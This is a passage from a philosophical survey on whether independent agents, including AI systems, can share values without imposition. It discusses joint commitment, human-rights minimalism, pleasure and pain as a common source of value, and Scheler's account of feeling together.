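# Whether independent agents can share values, and how minimal a common value system must be

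## What it means for separate agents to share a value

Philosophers have long asked whether agents, meaning people, animals and other beings that act for ends, could hold some values in common if their values formed separately. The question belongs mainly to moral and political philosophy, but it also draws on social ontology, the study of what groups, promises and institutions are. Some philosophers look for common ground in experience, above all in pleasure and pain. Others look for it in what reasoning with another person requires, in rules that parties with different aims could accept, or in the overlap between existing moral codes, which Michael Walzer calls thin morality. Still others hold that separate agents need not have any values in common. Whether a value is shared may also depend on how agents came to hold it. Few people would call a value shared if one party had forced it on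 all the rest, even if everyone now held it.

An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, an animal, an AI system or a hypothetical mind. A value is anything an agent considers worth having, protecting or bringing about, consistently enough that it guides the agent's choices. Agents are independent when their values formed separately and none of them controls the others' values. Independence comes in degrees. Two sisters who grew up in the same house are less independent than two strangers from different continents, and even the strangers are not fully independent, because they belong to the same species.

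An imposed value is one that an agent has because another agent put it there, and that the agent has no grounds of its own for accepting. If outside origin were enough, almost every value would count as imposed, because nearly everybody got their first values from parents and neighbours. A woman who learned honesty from her father, and who now has her own reasons to care about it, holds the value herself. An agent may find it hard to notice that it lacks such grounds. The philosopher Francesca De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, describes a case called "contagion", in which someone hates a certain population because his own people traditionally hate it, and believes that the hatred is grounded in himself. This is a marginal case of imposition, since the hatred came from a tradition rather than any one person, but it gives some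 reason to doubt that a value is an agent's own just because the agent sincerely says so.

### Values that point back to their holder

Suppose that Ann and Ben each hold the value "that I survive". The words are the same, but each value concerns its holder's own survival. Both have a painful, fatal illness, and there is only one dose of the cure. Without the dose, Ann will suffer 8 units and Ben 5 (illustrative numbers). The table shows how much each of them values each outcome, first if each cares only about surviving, and then if each cares only "that suffering end".

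| Outcome | "That I survive": Ann | "That I survive": Ben | "That suffering end": Ann | "That suffering end": Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the dose | 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Ben takes the dose | 0 | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| They fight and spill it | 0 | 0 | −13 | −13 |

If Ann and Ben each care only about their own survival, they want opposite things, and neither loses anything by fighting over the dose, because each values a spilled dose the same as one the other gets. If they instead care only about ending suffering, their scores match in every row, and Ben will give Ann the dose even though he will die without it.

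Both results depend on the situation as well as on the values. With two doses, the two people who each want to survive have nothing to fight about. If Ben wrongly believes that his pain is worse than Ann's, they can still quarrel over the dose while holding the same value.

Philosophers call a value agent-relative if its content refers to its holder, as in "that I survive", and agent-neutral if its content is the same whoever holds it, as in "that suffering end". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, for reasons rather than values, and Derek Parfit introduced the present terms in 1984. Nagel's test is to write out the general principle behind a reason and check whether its condition contains a variable that refers back to the person who has the reason. For example, someone's reason to phone a friend is agent-neutral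 if the principle is "if an act will make someone happy, then person *p* has reason to promote it", because the condition does not mention *p*. The reason is agent-relative if the principle is instead "if an act will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote it". For Parfit, an agent-neutral moral theory gives all agents common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different ones. Utilitarianism is neutral because it holds that everyone ought to promote welfare no matter whose it is, while egoism is relative because it holds that each person ought to promote their own.

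It is easy to mistake egoism for a shared value, because its principle applies to every agent alike. But a principle can apply to everyone and still send everyone after a different thing, as the survival columns of the table do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary speech two people "share" a reason when each would find the same activity pleasant, although neither thereby has any reason to help the other. (It also keeps the distinction apart from Christine Korsgaard's idea of intersubjective reasons, whose force one agent can communicate to another.)

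A neutral value does not always give its holders a joint project, either. The principle that an act's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it makes no reference to the person who holds it. Yet someone can accept it and have no reason to reduce the number of assaults that others commit, unless every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs, as Nagel assumed. A common system of values could therefore consist entirely of restraints, and the agents who accept it might never work together on anything.

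Some philosophers doubt that relative value exists. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, starts with two parents whose children compete for one job. The winner's parent calls the result good and the loser's parent calls it bad, but they do not disagree, any more than two card players disagree when the draw pile is on one player's left and the other's right. Because someone could reply that the parents are judging different things, a daughter's success and a son's failure, Cullity changes the case so that the children apply for different, equally good jobs and both succeed. Each parent can see that two good things have happened, but it still makes sense for each to celebrate their own child's success more. On his account, a good thing is one that it is fitting to favour, and what is fitting can depend on who is responding, just as a plate of oysters is desirable only for someone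 who will enjoy it. If he is right, the parents share a neutral value (it is good when a young person finds work) but also hold different relative values. Most actual agents probably hold both kinds of value.

### From coincidence to joint commitment

Ann and Ben could both value the end of suffering without having heard of each other. Their values would coincide, but it would be odd for either to speak of "our" value. Common knowledge is one way to bring them closer. According to Seumas Miller's review of the book *Joint Commitment*, Ann and Ben have common knowledge of something roughly when both truly believe it, Ann truly believes that Ben believes it, and so on. Two agents can then share a value in the sense that both believe the same thing is valuable and have common knowledge that they both believe this.

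Margaret Gilbert, the philosopher whose book Miller was reviewing, thinks this is still not enough. In Gilbert's *Walking Together*, Jack and Sue walk side by side, each with the personal goal of walking alongside the other. Sue might still suspect that the reclusive Jack hopes she will turn back. Gilbert writes that the matching goals put the two "no closer together as far as they are concerned". Common knowledge would remove Sue's suspicion, but on Gilbert's view it would not give either of them a claim on the other. *Mind the Economy/Justice 160*, a newspaper column in Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the example of Anna and Bruno, who have set out on a walk together. If Anna stops without a word and Bruno asks what she is doing, he is not just expressing a disappointed preference but asserting a claim, which he would not have if they merely knew that they had similar intentions.

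For Gilbert, the claim comes from a joint commitment, which people make together and, unless they have some special understanding, can only cancel together. According to the paper *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015), people form one when each openly expresses readiness to enter it and it is common knowledge that they all have done so. Saying "Shall we dance?" and "Yes! Let's" is enough to form one. Each party then has the standing to demand that the others conform and to rebuke them if they don't.

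People can jointly commit to believing or valuing something "as a body", which means acting and talking together as a single believer or valuer would. If Betty and Joe have a joint commitment to believe that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when Joe says he is about to prove an important theorem. Gilbert does not claim that a joint commitment creates a new centre of consciousness.

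In a 2005 essay that De Vecchi quotes at length, Gilbert treats having a value as believing that some item has a certain value. On her account, people share a value collectively when they have a joint commitment "to believe as a body that some item I has a certain value v". A value shared in this way binds people together because it gives them "the standing to intervene in one another's lives". She thinks that values that merely coincide do not unify people, because they give no such standing.

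Oddly, this account allows a group to jointly commit to believing something that no member personally believes, as Line Edslev Andersen (2017) points out. The members need only have expressed, perhaps tacitly, their willingness to let it stand as the group's belief. So a board of directors could collectively value punctuality while every director privately thinks it silly. This makes it easier for agents with very different values to share one, since nobody has to change their mind.

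A joint commitment does not rule out imposition either. Gilbert holds that the parties to an agreement have standing to make demands on each other, regardless of the circumstances in which they made it. A party who gave in under pressure would then owe it to the others to conform to a value he has no grounds of his own to accept.

Miller objects that people can act together without being obligated to each other. John and Mary, two strangers, are locked in adjacent hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert a key within five minutes. They have learned all this separately, and it is common knowledge between them. Surely both will insert their keys, although they have expressed no readiness to each other and made no agreement. If a fly on the wall distracts John and he misses the deadline, Mary will be irritated, but Miller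 thinks John has only failed to act rationally and has not broken an obligation.

This looks to me like a serious problem for Gilbert's account of acting together. It seems a smaller problem for her account of shared values, because she could agree that Mary has no claim on John. Perhaps more interestingly, Mary and John cooperate perfectly well although each wants his or her own chocolate, a value of the same form as "that I survive". The machine happens to reward them together, whereas the single dose put Ann and Ben in conflict.

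De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats a value as just one more thing people can have beliefs about, so that a joint commitment concerning justice unifies a group in the same way as one concerning the weather. Gilbert comes close to granting this when she writes that a group need not have collective values and can rest on other beliefs or on rules laid down by fiat. De Vecchi thinks this leaves out what is special about values, which is that some unite people by their nature and others divide them. Several people can enjoy a loaf of bread only by cutting it up, but any number can take in the beauty of a painting without diminishing it, and solidarity cannot exist unless people have it together. Following the phenomenologist Max Scheler, she holds that people share the values that unite them most fully by feeling them together.

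She seems right that content matters. Ann and Ben could jointly commit to the view that each should grab the dose, but they would then fight over it, which is a strange sort of unity. But her alternative does not supply what Gilbert was looking for, because two visitors who admire the same painting do not yet owe each other anything.

### Two ways for a common system to be small

A common system is the set of values or rules that several independent agents all hold or all accept, and a lean system is a common system with few items. Writers on the subject often use "minimal" instead of "lean", but the word conflates two ideas. The philosopher Joshua Cohen distinguished them in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004) when replying to Michael Ignatieff, who had argued that human rights can win universal assent only as a thin theory, a statement of the minimal conditions for any life at all.

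Cohen uses the term "substantive minimalism" for the view that human rights cover little, essentially protection against forcible attacks on bodily security. Justificatory minimalism concerns the premises someone must accept in order to accept the rights. It requires defenders of the rights to state them without relying on any particular religion or philosophy. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions leading to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, expressed the idea this way: "we agree about the rights, but on condition that no one asks us why."

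The Declaration lists many rights but rests on few premises. It covers education, work, culture and political participation as well as bodily security, but the United Nations rejected proposals to mention God or nature in it and left believers and unbelievers to find their own reasons for accepting it. A single short rule can also rest on many premises. Cohen mentions the older Catholic doctrine that "error has no rights", which nobody could accept in its intended sense without also accepting much theology about what the truth is and which church has it.

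Ignatieff argues that human rights must be acceptable to people with very different outlooks, so they must rest on few premises and there cannot be many of them. Cohen replies that this would follow if the task were to find what existing traditions already agree on, since they may well agree on little more than bodily security. He proposes instead that people work out reasonable standards for all political societies, knowing that traditions differ but setting aside what each one teaches. The adherents of each tradition then look for grounds within it to support those standards. Confucian ethics, for example, has no concept of human rights, but it gives people duties to their families and rulers. Someone facing slavery or arbitrary arrest cannot reliably fulfil those duties, so a Confucian can demand protection from such things in the name of duty. Similarly, the Catholic Church reinterpreted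 human dignity at the Second Vatican Council to support religious toleration.

Cohen thinks the list of human rights is limited. In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* he argues that there is no such right, although he believes that justice requires democracy. He considers human rights only a part of what justice demands, because outsiders should respect a people's self-determination and tolerate reasonable disagreement about justice. But self-determination itself requires some process that represents the members' interests, which is already more than bodily security.

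It is debatable how few premises are needed. *Grounding Human Rights in a Pluralist World* concludes that minimalist strategies cannot fully avoid the controversies their proponents hoped to escape, because belief in human rights needs substantive assumptions that minimalists already hold and tend to play down. Cohen's own proposal makes at least one such assumption. He bases the rights on membership, the idea that a political society must give due consideration to the interests of everyone in it, and a convinced defender of a caste system would reject that at the outset. There may also be reasons for a short list other than winning assent. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, argues that wanting a theory that gives determinate answers favours a minimal one.

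Cohen was writing about human beings and their governments, which already have a great deal in common. Can independent agents in general share values, in a stronger sense than having values of the same form, without one agent imposing them on the others? If so, how much can their common value system include?

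## Pleasure and pain as a common source of value

Ann and Ben agreed about the dose when both cared only that suffering end, but so far they have had no reason to care about that. One possible reason is that both of them have suffered. A person in pain does not need anyone to tell her that it is bad. If what she learns from her own pain is also true of everyone else's, then every agent that can feel pain has its own reason to hold the same value, and nobody has to impose it.

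The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette has worked this idea out at length. Rawlette (2016), in *The feeling of value*, claims that conscious experience includes direct experience of value. She first made the case in her doctoral dissertation, under the name Sharon Hewitt. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, proposes that badness is a felt quality of experience, as redness is, and that goodness is another. Applied to shared values, her argument goes roughly like this:

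1. Some experiences feel bad, and their badness simply is that feeling.
2. The feeling of badness is the same quality in every bad experience, whoever has it.
3. Nothing in this quality restricts its badness to the person who feels it, so it gives anyone who could prevent it a reason to do so.
4. Anyone who has been in pain knows the quality first-hand, and therefore has her own grounds for wanting to prevent it anywhere.

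The same steps apply to pleasure, except that agents have reason to promote it. The conclusion is an agent-neutral value that agents can share without ever having met.

Hewitt is a moral realist: she thinks some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Pain exists only in minds, but on her view a man who has learned to believe that pain purifies the soul still feels its badness. She also insists that only the feeling is bad in itself. Someone may find a new food disgusting at first and like it after a few tries, although it tastes just as salty as before. So two agents can avoid quite different things and still share this value.

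### Pain that does not bother people

Some people report pain but do not mind it. In a condition called pain asymbolia, which can follow brain damage, patients say that a pinprick hurts but may smile at it and not try to pull away. Hewitt discusses similar reports from people who have taken morphine, had a lobotomy or suffered lesions in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain. If someone can be in pain and not care, badness does not seem to belong to pain itself. The philosopher Richard Hall concludes that a pain is unpleasant only because the person has a separate attitude of disliking it.

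Hewitt answers that ordinary pain has two parts. One is the sensation of bodily harm, which may be sharp or dull and differs between a burn and a stab. The other is the feeling of badness. Morphine can remove the badness and leave the sensation, so the patient truthfully reports a pain that does not bother her. This distinction also lets Hewitt answer Sharon Street, who asks realists what they would say about someone who came to enjoy sensations that others find painful. Hewitt can say that these sensations are harmless in themselves, because the badness is a separate feeling.

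Hall's view, however, fits the morphine patients equally well, since they may have lost only the urge to make the sensation stop. Hewitt therefore tries to show that aversion involves a feeling in addition to any urge. She cites a woman whose brain a researcher stimulated through implanted electrodes. The woman smiled and laughed as if she liked it, but one day she became angry and said that she did not enjoy it at all. Hewitt also mentions people with severed spinal cords, whose legs pull away from a harmful stimulus although they feel nothing.

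These cases show that outward behaviour is a poor guide to feeling. They do not rule out that pain is bad only because of an inner urge to escape it, since the angry patient may well have had that urge. Hewitt's better example is newborn babies, who seem to suffer though they cannot plan an escape or even understand cause and effect. She admits that this is not conclusive either.

This disagreement matters a good deal for shared values. If the badness of Ann's pain is a quality of the pain, Ben might recognise the same quality in his own. If the badness is only Ann's wish that her pain stop, then Ann and Ben each have a wish about themselves, as they did when each wanted only to survive.

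### One quality in many experiences

Pleasures can feel very different from one another, as a rock concert and a glass of good wine do, and so can pains, such as a toothache and a bereavement. The philosopher Alan Fuchs, whom Hewitt quotes, looked inward for a sensation common to all pleasures and found none. If he is right, even one person's pleasures are not all valuable in the same way, and we are unlikely to find one value shared by many agents.

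Hewitt thinks people overlook the common quality because it is nearly always there. She borrows Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness may be like the volume of a sound. A violin and a drill have no note in common, but both are loud to some degree. She also cites experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and others, in which subjects rated the pleasantness of, for example, various mixtures of sweet and sour, and could later adjust one of the ingredients. They tended to choose the combination with the highest sum of their earlier ratings. Subjects did much the same when weighing a cold room against playing a video game, or physical pain against money.

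People can evidently put very different experiences on one scale, but Hewitt concedes that this doesn't show they find a common quality in them. A family can also consistently compare a holiday with a new boiler, though the two don't feel alike. Her other evidence comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who found that physical pain and social distress use some of the same brain pathways. Opioids relieve both, including the distress of animals separated from their companions. This makes a common feeling more plausible, but Hewitt thinks only introspection can settle the matter, and she and Fuchs disagree about introspection.

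Even if she is right about each person taken alone, Ann cannot inspect Ben's pain. She has to infer that it feels bad in the way hers does, from his behaviour and from how similar his body is to hers. The inference is fairly safe for two human beings and gets weaker for an octopus or a machine. (Comparing how intense the feelings are is harder still.)

### From one's own pain to anyone's

Hewitt gives two main reasons for thinking that Ann's pain counts for Ben too. The first is that, as pain is experienced, someone in agony feels that anyone who can help ought to, not merely that she herself has a reason to escape it. The second is that felt badness is perfectly simple. It has a degree, but it contains no instructions about what to do or who should do it. Since it includes no reference to Ann, there seems to be no basis for saying that it counts only for her.

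A critic can answer that it doesn't mention Ben either. An unpleasant feeling that contains no instructions to anybody might give everyone a reason to act, or it might give no one a reason. Hewitt says the feeling is one of "ought-not-to-be-ness", and if so, the feeling already includes a reason. Critics suspect she has read this "ought" into the words "feels bad", which need only mean that the experience is unpleasant. A blogger's *Book Review Notes* (2021) on Rawlette's book suggest that some people may be blind to ought-to-be-ness and notice only that a feeling is unbearable to them. They would avoid pain as energetically as anyone else, but would learn nothing about other people's pain from their own.

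Hewitt builds another argument on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagines surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, with copies of Greta Garbo's. At the start he is Parfit and by the end he is not, but no single cell seems to make the difference. If a future pain gives Parfit a reason to act only when it will be his own, then either the pain stops counting for him at some exact number of replaced cells, or it counts less and less as the patient comes to resemble him less. Hewitt finds an exact number indefensible, and she thinks the sliding scale is as arbitrary as caring about a future person to the extent that he will wear the same colour of shirt.

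The sliding scale is not that silly, however. Parfit's plans and memories connect him to the man he will be next week much more closely than a shirt does, and plenty of people already care less about themselves at ninety than about themselves next week. The argument is a problem for an egoist who believes in a sharp boundary around the self, but one who accepts a gradual boundary can go on ignoring strangers.

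Hewitt accepts that an agent could predict each of Ben's winces and describe exactly what he is feeling, yet not care at all. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. An agent with no concern for suffering, and no other motive that would require such concern, may never be led to help Ben, and it would have made no mistake by Williams's standards. Hewitt replies that it still has a reason to help Ben, in the sense that things would be better if it did.

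Even if that is correct, the agent shares a reason with Ann and Ben but not a value, because the reason does not guide anything the agent does. The agent might even use its excellent understanding of pain to torture people more efficiently. Understanding pain by feeling a copy of it might not help either. The agent would want the copy to stop, and the easiest way to stop it might be to think about something other than Ben.

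In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Hewitt says that people who believe in objective value will try to picture the pain of strangers accurately, and that doing so affects what they want to do. That is plausible for humans, most of whom have some sympathy to begin with. The blogger doubts even this, arguing that people may look after themselves simply because hunger and pain are hard to bear, while neglecting someone else is quite bearable.

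Some agents may feel nothing, and the argument would not apply to them. Hewitt thinks that nobody could explain felt badness to a being that had never experienced it, just as nobody could explain colour to a person born blind. She told 80,000 Hours that such a being might still want things and seek them, but would lack our concept of intrinsic goodness. She suspects that a person without these feelings would behave very oddly, and points to patients with impaired emotions who have great difficulty making decisions. Even if human brains need feelings to make decisions, it doesn't follow that every possible agent does.

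A common system built on pleasure and pain would also not protect unfeeling agents for their own sake. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that this would be a mistake if they were autonomous, because autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing that happens to it can make its life go better or worse. He allows that on some plausible views autonomy requires consciousness, in which case autonomous agents and agents that feel would overlap more than they seem to.

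### Emotions common to mammals

Making an AI system more intelligent does not guarantee that it will acquire human-compatible values. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, begin from Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They give the example of a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family dog is nutritious and serves it for dinner. The robot does this because it does not know what the dog means to the family, not out of malice.

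Some researchers hope that an AI system could infer what people value from what they do. The system has to start with a rough guess, though, and a better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and probably make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning. Sarma and Hay propose basing the guess on what humans share with other mammals. They use Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on evolutionarily old structures below the cortex. Sarma and Hay describe human values as the product of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history.

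The starting point could therefore be much simpler than human values appear, and some apparent conflicts might disappear. Sarma and Hay imagine two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other Italian, but the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so Thai food would satisfy both. Sarma and Hay suggest that a more intelligent system might find similar solutions to conflicts between whole cultures.

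This claim is much more modest than Hewitt's, because it does not depend on whether anything is objectively bad, but it also does less to establish a common value. Two stags in the rutting season have the same systems for lust and rage, and those systems make them fight. A lost lamb and a lost child both feel panic, but each wants its own mother. Most of the seven emotions produce values of the same form as "that I survive". Agents with such values may not find an option that suits them all, as the friends in the restaurant did with the spicy noodle dish. Care comes closer to a common value, since it makes one animal look after another, but it mainly benefits the animal's own young and companions.

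Mammals also inherited these systems from common ancestors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an agent with a different history would value. Sarma and Hay offer an AI system a first hypothesis about human beings, which the system would then revise. They do not claim that the system would feel fear or affection, or have any reason of its own to care about beings that do.

### The symmetry theory of valence

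Michael Johnson and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a small organisation that studies consciousness, hope to include any being that feels. They hold valence realism, the view that how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels is a definite fact that science could in principle measure. Johnson notes that some people think cows suffer more than we do because they have less intellect to dull the feeling, while others think they suffer less because they lack language. He does not know who is right, but he is confident that the question has a right answer.

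Johnson's symmetry theory of valence is a guess about what one would have to measure to tell how pleasant an experience is. It presupposes that for each conscious experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure. According to the theory, the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. A thing is more symmetrical the more ways one can transform it and leave it looking the same. A square, for example, has more symmetry than other rectangles because it also looks the same after a quarter turn. The theory concerns the structure of the experience, and Johnson distinguishes this from the symmetry of whatever causes the experience and from symmetry in brain networks. It therefore doesn't imply that people enjoy looking at symmetrical shapes.

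Evidence for the theory is thin. Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object for a single human experience, so researchers must test the theory through stand-ins such as regular patterns in brain activity. Johnson thinks it fits some existing models, including one of orgasm and one of how the brain keeps track of the body, and the institute planned to begin its own tests in 2021. Neither the fit nor the plan is a confirmed prediction, so the theory remains a conjecture.

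Johnson's theory may also be hard to refute. People often find perfect symmetry boring, but Johnson suggests that boredom evolved to stop us from getting stuck on easy pleasures. He also thinks that feelings depend on the brain's physical make-up, while reports of feelings depend on the computations it carries out. Evolution has kept feelings and reports roughly matched. If an experimenter managed to separate them, the subject might say she felt fine when she did not, and it is unclear what other evidence the experimenter could use.

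One critic of the theory imagined a program that learns from rewards, protects its injured limbs and takes painkillers. Its designer could make it seek, avoid or ignore symmetrical internal states without changing its outward behaviour much. Johnson replied that evolution would not produce a creature that sought its own suffering, and that an engineer would find it extremely hard to build one. But he grants that valence and behaviour are not directly linked and only tend to coincide in evolved animals. If one being can flee an unpleasant experience while another pursues an equally unpleasant one, then unpleasantness alone does not give them a common aim.

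Johnson nevertheless thought that a theory of valence would help with AI, and in 2015 he listed ten possible uses for one. If happiness is an important part of what people value, an exact definition would make it easier to decide what an AI system should promote and to give the system that goal. Even if happiness is only a part, people could ask the system, before it carried out a plan, how much of the pattern that fits the definition would remain in the world afterwards, and treat a sharp drop as a warning. The definition could also help them notice suffering in badly designed AI systems, or in simulated people whom an AI system had created to study human preferences.

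Johnson does not want AI systems to care only about pleasure and pain. He describes himself as closer to a virtue ethicist than to a utilitarian, and presents the symmetry theory as a claim about what valence is, not as a moral theory. The check on plans seems the most useful of his suggestions, because it requires only that suffering matter a great deal. But an AI system with a perfect definition of suffering could still be like the agent that understood Ben and did nothing, so someone would also have to make it care about suffering.

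### Feelings given by a designer

A designer could try to make the system care by giving it feelings of its own. This looks like an especially thorough imposition, since the system would have no say in whether it could suffer. But humans did not choose to be able to suffer either. Evolution gave us that capacity, and we still usually think of our dislike of being burned as our own.

The forum post *Contra hard moral anti-realism* treats valence as the test of whether a value is one's own. It argues that if you ultimately value something other than somebody's experience, either that thing is really a means to better experiences or "a nonsentient process has at some point had write access to your values." But evolution is also a nonsentient process, and it determined what hurts. Hewitt faces a similar problem. She rejects theories that base value on desires, partly because our desires depend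 on our evolutionary history and somebody could change them by rewiring our brains. *Book Review Notes* points out that the same is true of what we find pleasant and unpleasant.

Hewitt can reply that rewiring a brain changes which things hurt, but not what being hurt feels like. If she is right, a system that feels pain has its own grounds for wanting pain to end, so nobody has imposed that value on it, even if an engineer gave it the ability to feel pain. The blogger also asks whether someone who calls a feeling good because the feeling compels her to has really judged anything. The question is fair, but it applies to humans as much as to machines.

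It matters a great deal what the engineer connects the feelings to. Suppose she builds a system that suffers whenever it disobeys her. It has its own reasons to avoid suffering but none to value obedience, so it obeys as a prisoner obeys a guard. If it has come to care about obeying for its own sake, its obedience is an imposed value. Otherwise it is acting under threat. A system that had feelings without this connection could not object that she had coerced it or imposed a value on it. It might reasonably object that she had created a being that could suffer, but that objection is about harm, not imposed values. However, she would have no guarantee that this system would care about anyone else's pain.

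### What valence leaves open

A common system based on valence would be very simple. Hewitt's quality varies only from extremely bad to extremely good, and everything else is valuable only for its effects on experience. In Joshua Cohen's terms, the system covers little, but justifying it in Hewitt's way requires many premises. Its defenders have to accept that badness is a feeling, that it is the same feeling in everyone, and that it counts for everyone. Agents could instead agree that suffering is bad without asking one another why, as Maritain recommended for human rights.

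Even if they agreed on this much, they would still have plenty to disagree about. Suppose Ann is suffering 8 units and Ben 5, and a nurse has one injection, which would bring Ann down to 6 or Ben down to 2 (the numbers are again illustrative). Treating Ben would lower the total to 10, and treating Ann would lower it only to 11. Someone who wants as little total suffering as possible will therefore choose Ben, while someone who thinks the worst-off person should come first will choose Ann, even though both know what pain is like.

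Hewitt believes that the nature of felt value shows we should add up amounts of it. A fifth slice of pizza is worth less than the first because pizza is good only for satisfying hunger and giving pleasure, and by then it does little of either. But pleasure is good in itself, so the next unit of it is worth as much as the last, however much there already is. We would need some further moral fact to justify doing anything other than adding, and she does not think we know of one.

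This shows at most that Ann's pain is no less bad because Ben is in pain too, not that the nurse must treat a unit of relief as equally urgent whoever receives it. Addition is a claim about how to combine different people's experiences, and Ann could not have learned it from her own pain, which contains no information about Ben's. Addition also implies that for any population of happy people, some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better, which Parfit called repugnant. A person can reject that conclusion without being mistaken about what pleasure feels like.

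Pleasure and pain also don't supply any rule about promises or liberty. If Anna promised Bruno a walk and breaking the promise would produce slightly more pleasure overall, nothing in the quality of anyone's experience gives him a claim on her. Hewitt defends such rules by their consequences, and thinks that in practice a utilitarian will rarely override another person's autonomy. But the consequences depend on who is involved. Humans resent coercion and feel let down by broken promises. Agents who did not mind either would have less reason to adopt the rules, and could disagree with us about the rules even if they shared our entire view of suffering.

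Hewitt is not certain that experience is all that matters, even for human beings. A listener to the 80,000 Hours podcast asked about a married couple in which each spouse has secretly been given a robot in place of the other. Both stay as happy as before and never find out. Hewitt said that she might prefer to keep her real husband but suspected that this was only a preference. She added that if she had a doubt about her theory, it was here, because she feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings either of them.

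## Whether two minds can share one experience

Even if pain feels bad in the same way to everyone, Ann can only infer that Ben's pain feels like hers. If she could feel his pain herself, she would not have to infer this, and she might want it to stop for the same reason he does. They would then have a common value without any argument about whether his pain gives her a reason.

People use "sharing an experience" to mean different things. Ann and Ben may have two headaches that feel exactly alike, as two strangers in different cities could. They may have two experiences that depend on each other, so that neither would be what it is without the other. Or they may both feel a single headache.

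### Grieving together

Max Scheler's best-known example is two parents mourning their dead child. According to *The Phenomenality and Intentional Structure of We-Experiences* (Salice, 2020), Scheler thought the parents feel the "same" sorrow, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant. He at least thought that their feelings are connected, not merely parallel.

Scheler distinguished feeling together from several things that resemble it. De Vecchi illustrates them with two artists making something together. If both feel the beauty of the work as they create it, each responding to the other, they are feeling together. If one finds the work grotesque and the other doesn't, the second may still sympathise with the first, who need not notice. In empathy, one artist grasps what the other feels but may not feel it herself. Emotional contagion, as with the inherited hatred, merges people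 into a false "we", whereas people who feel together remain distinct individuals.

The parents share a value in a fuller sense than two admirers of a painting who have never met. But each parent loved the child before they grieved. A lodger who had never cared about the child could sit up with them all night without feeling their grief. Sharing a feeling may strengthen a common value, but in this example it depends on one the parents already had.

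Empathy may be a better source of new common values. Scheler observed that we often come to appreciate a work of art through another person's appreciation of it, and then realise how limited our own sense of art was. If Ben finds opera tedious and Ann's delight helps him hear what is good in it, he has gained a value from her. She has not imposed it, because he can now hear for himself why the music is worth listening to.

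### Bread and works of art

Scheler ranked values from what is agreeable to the senses, through the values of life and of persons, up to the holy. One of his criteria was that a value is higher the less people have to divide it for several of them to enjoy it. By this test the beauty of a painting ranks above the taste of a loaf of bread. He argued that sensory pleasures take up space. The sweetness of sugar is spread through the sugar, and the pleasure is spread over the tongue, so two people can enjoy one lump only by splitting it. He also held that nothing unites people more closely than worshipping together. De Vecchi infers that values are more sharable the less divisible they are.

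This seems to count against building a common system on pleasure and pain, which Scheler ranks near the bottom. But he was writing about enjoying a good thing, and people can also care about things they don't enjoy. Ann and Ben can both want suffering to end even though they cannot both swallow the single dose, and neither cares less because the other cares too.

Some cases at both ends of the ranking also fit it poorly. A wood fire warms everyone in the room without reducing anyone's share, though warmth is among the most sensory pleasures. Two congregations that revere the same shrine may fight over who controls it. Scheler could reply that they are fighting over a building rather than the holy, but by the same reasoning two hungry people are fighting over bread rather than the pleasantness of eating. How much a value divides people appears to depend mostly on the thing they need in order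 to enjoy it.

### What makes an experience "ours"

Suppose a man sees the film *Parasite* and recommends it to a friend, who watches it alone and also likes it. Their experiences are similar, but would have been different if they had watched it together. Salice, who uses this example, calls the experience each would then have had a "we-experience".

Common knowledge does not explain the difference. Salice imagines two strangers in a cinema who annoy each other, one by talking and the other by laughing too loudly. Each can tell that the other is enjoying the film, and each knows that the other can tell. They still would not say afterward that they had enjoyed it together. It also isn't enough for two people's mental states to depend on each other. On some theories of perception, what a person perceives is part of her perceiving it, so even two mortal enemies who watch each other have experiences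 that partly constitute each other.

Salice thinks the missing ingredient is a sense of belonging to a group. Two strangers laugh separately through the first half of the film. During the interval they discover that they are both expats and support the same football team, and in the second half they laugh together. Each now thinks of himself as one of "us", which both describes him as a member and inclines him to act like one. Salice compares this way of thinking to a hen's food call, which signals to the chicks that there is food and also gets them to come. Each man's enjoyment now feels to him like *our* enjoyment. There are still two enjoyments, but they involve the same "us", which exists only because both men think of themselves this way.

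If only one of two people thinks of himself as part of an "us", there is no "us" and he is mistaken. Salice holds that he is not having a we-experience, although he may be unable to tell the difference. This makes it doubtful that a common value comes from the link between the experiences. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that she and Ben are grieving together. She will comfort him just as she would if she were right, because she acts on how she thinks of herself, and Ben's actual feelings make no difference until she learns of them.

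A sense of belonging leads people to help one another, but mainly within the group, and to favour members over outsiders. Psychologists have found that even a common preference for Paul Klee over Wassily Kandinsky can be enough to create this sense of belonging. Salice notes that people can also dislike something together, so a we-experience could also support a common hatred. His account mainly covers emotions between a few people who are face to face, so it is of little use for agents that have never met.

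### Linked brains

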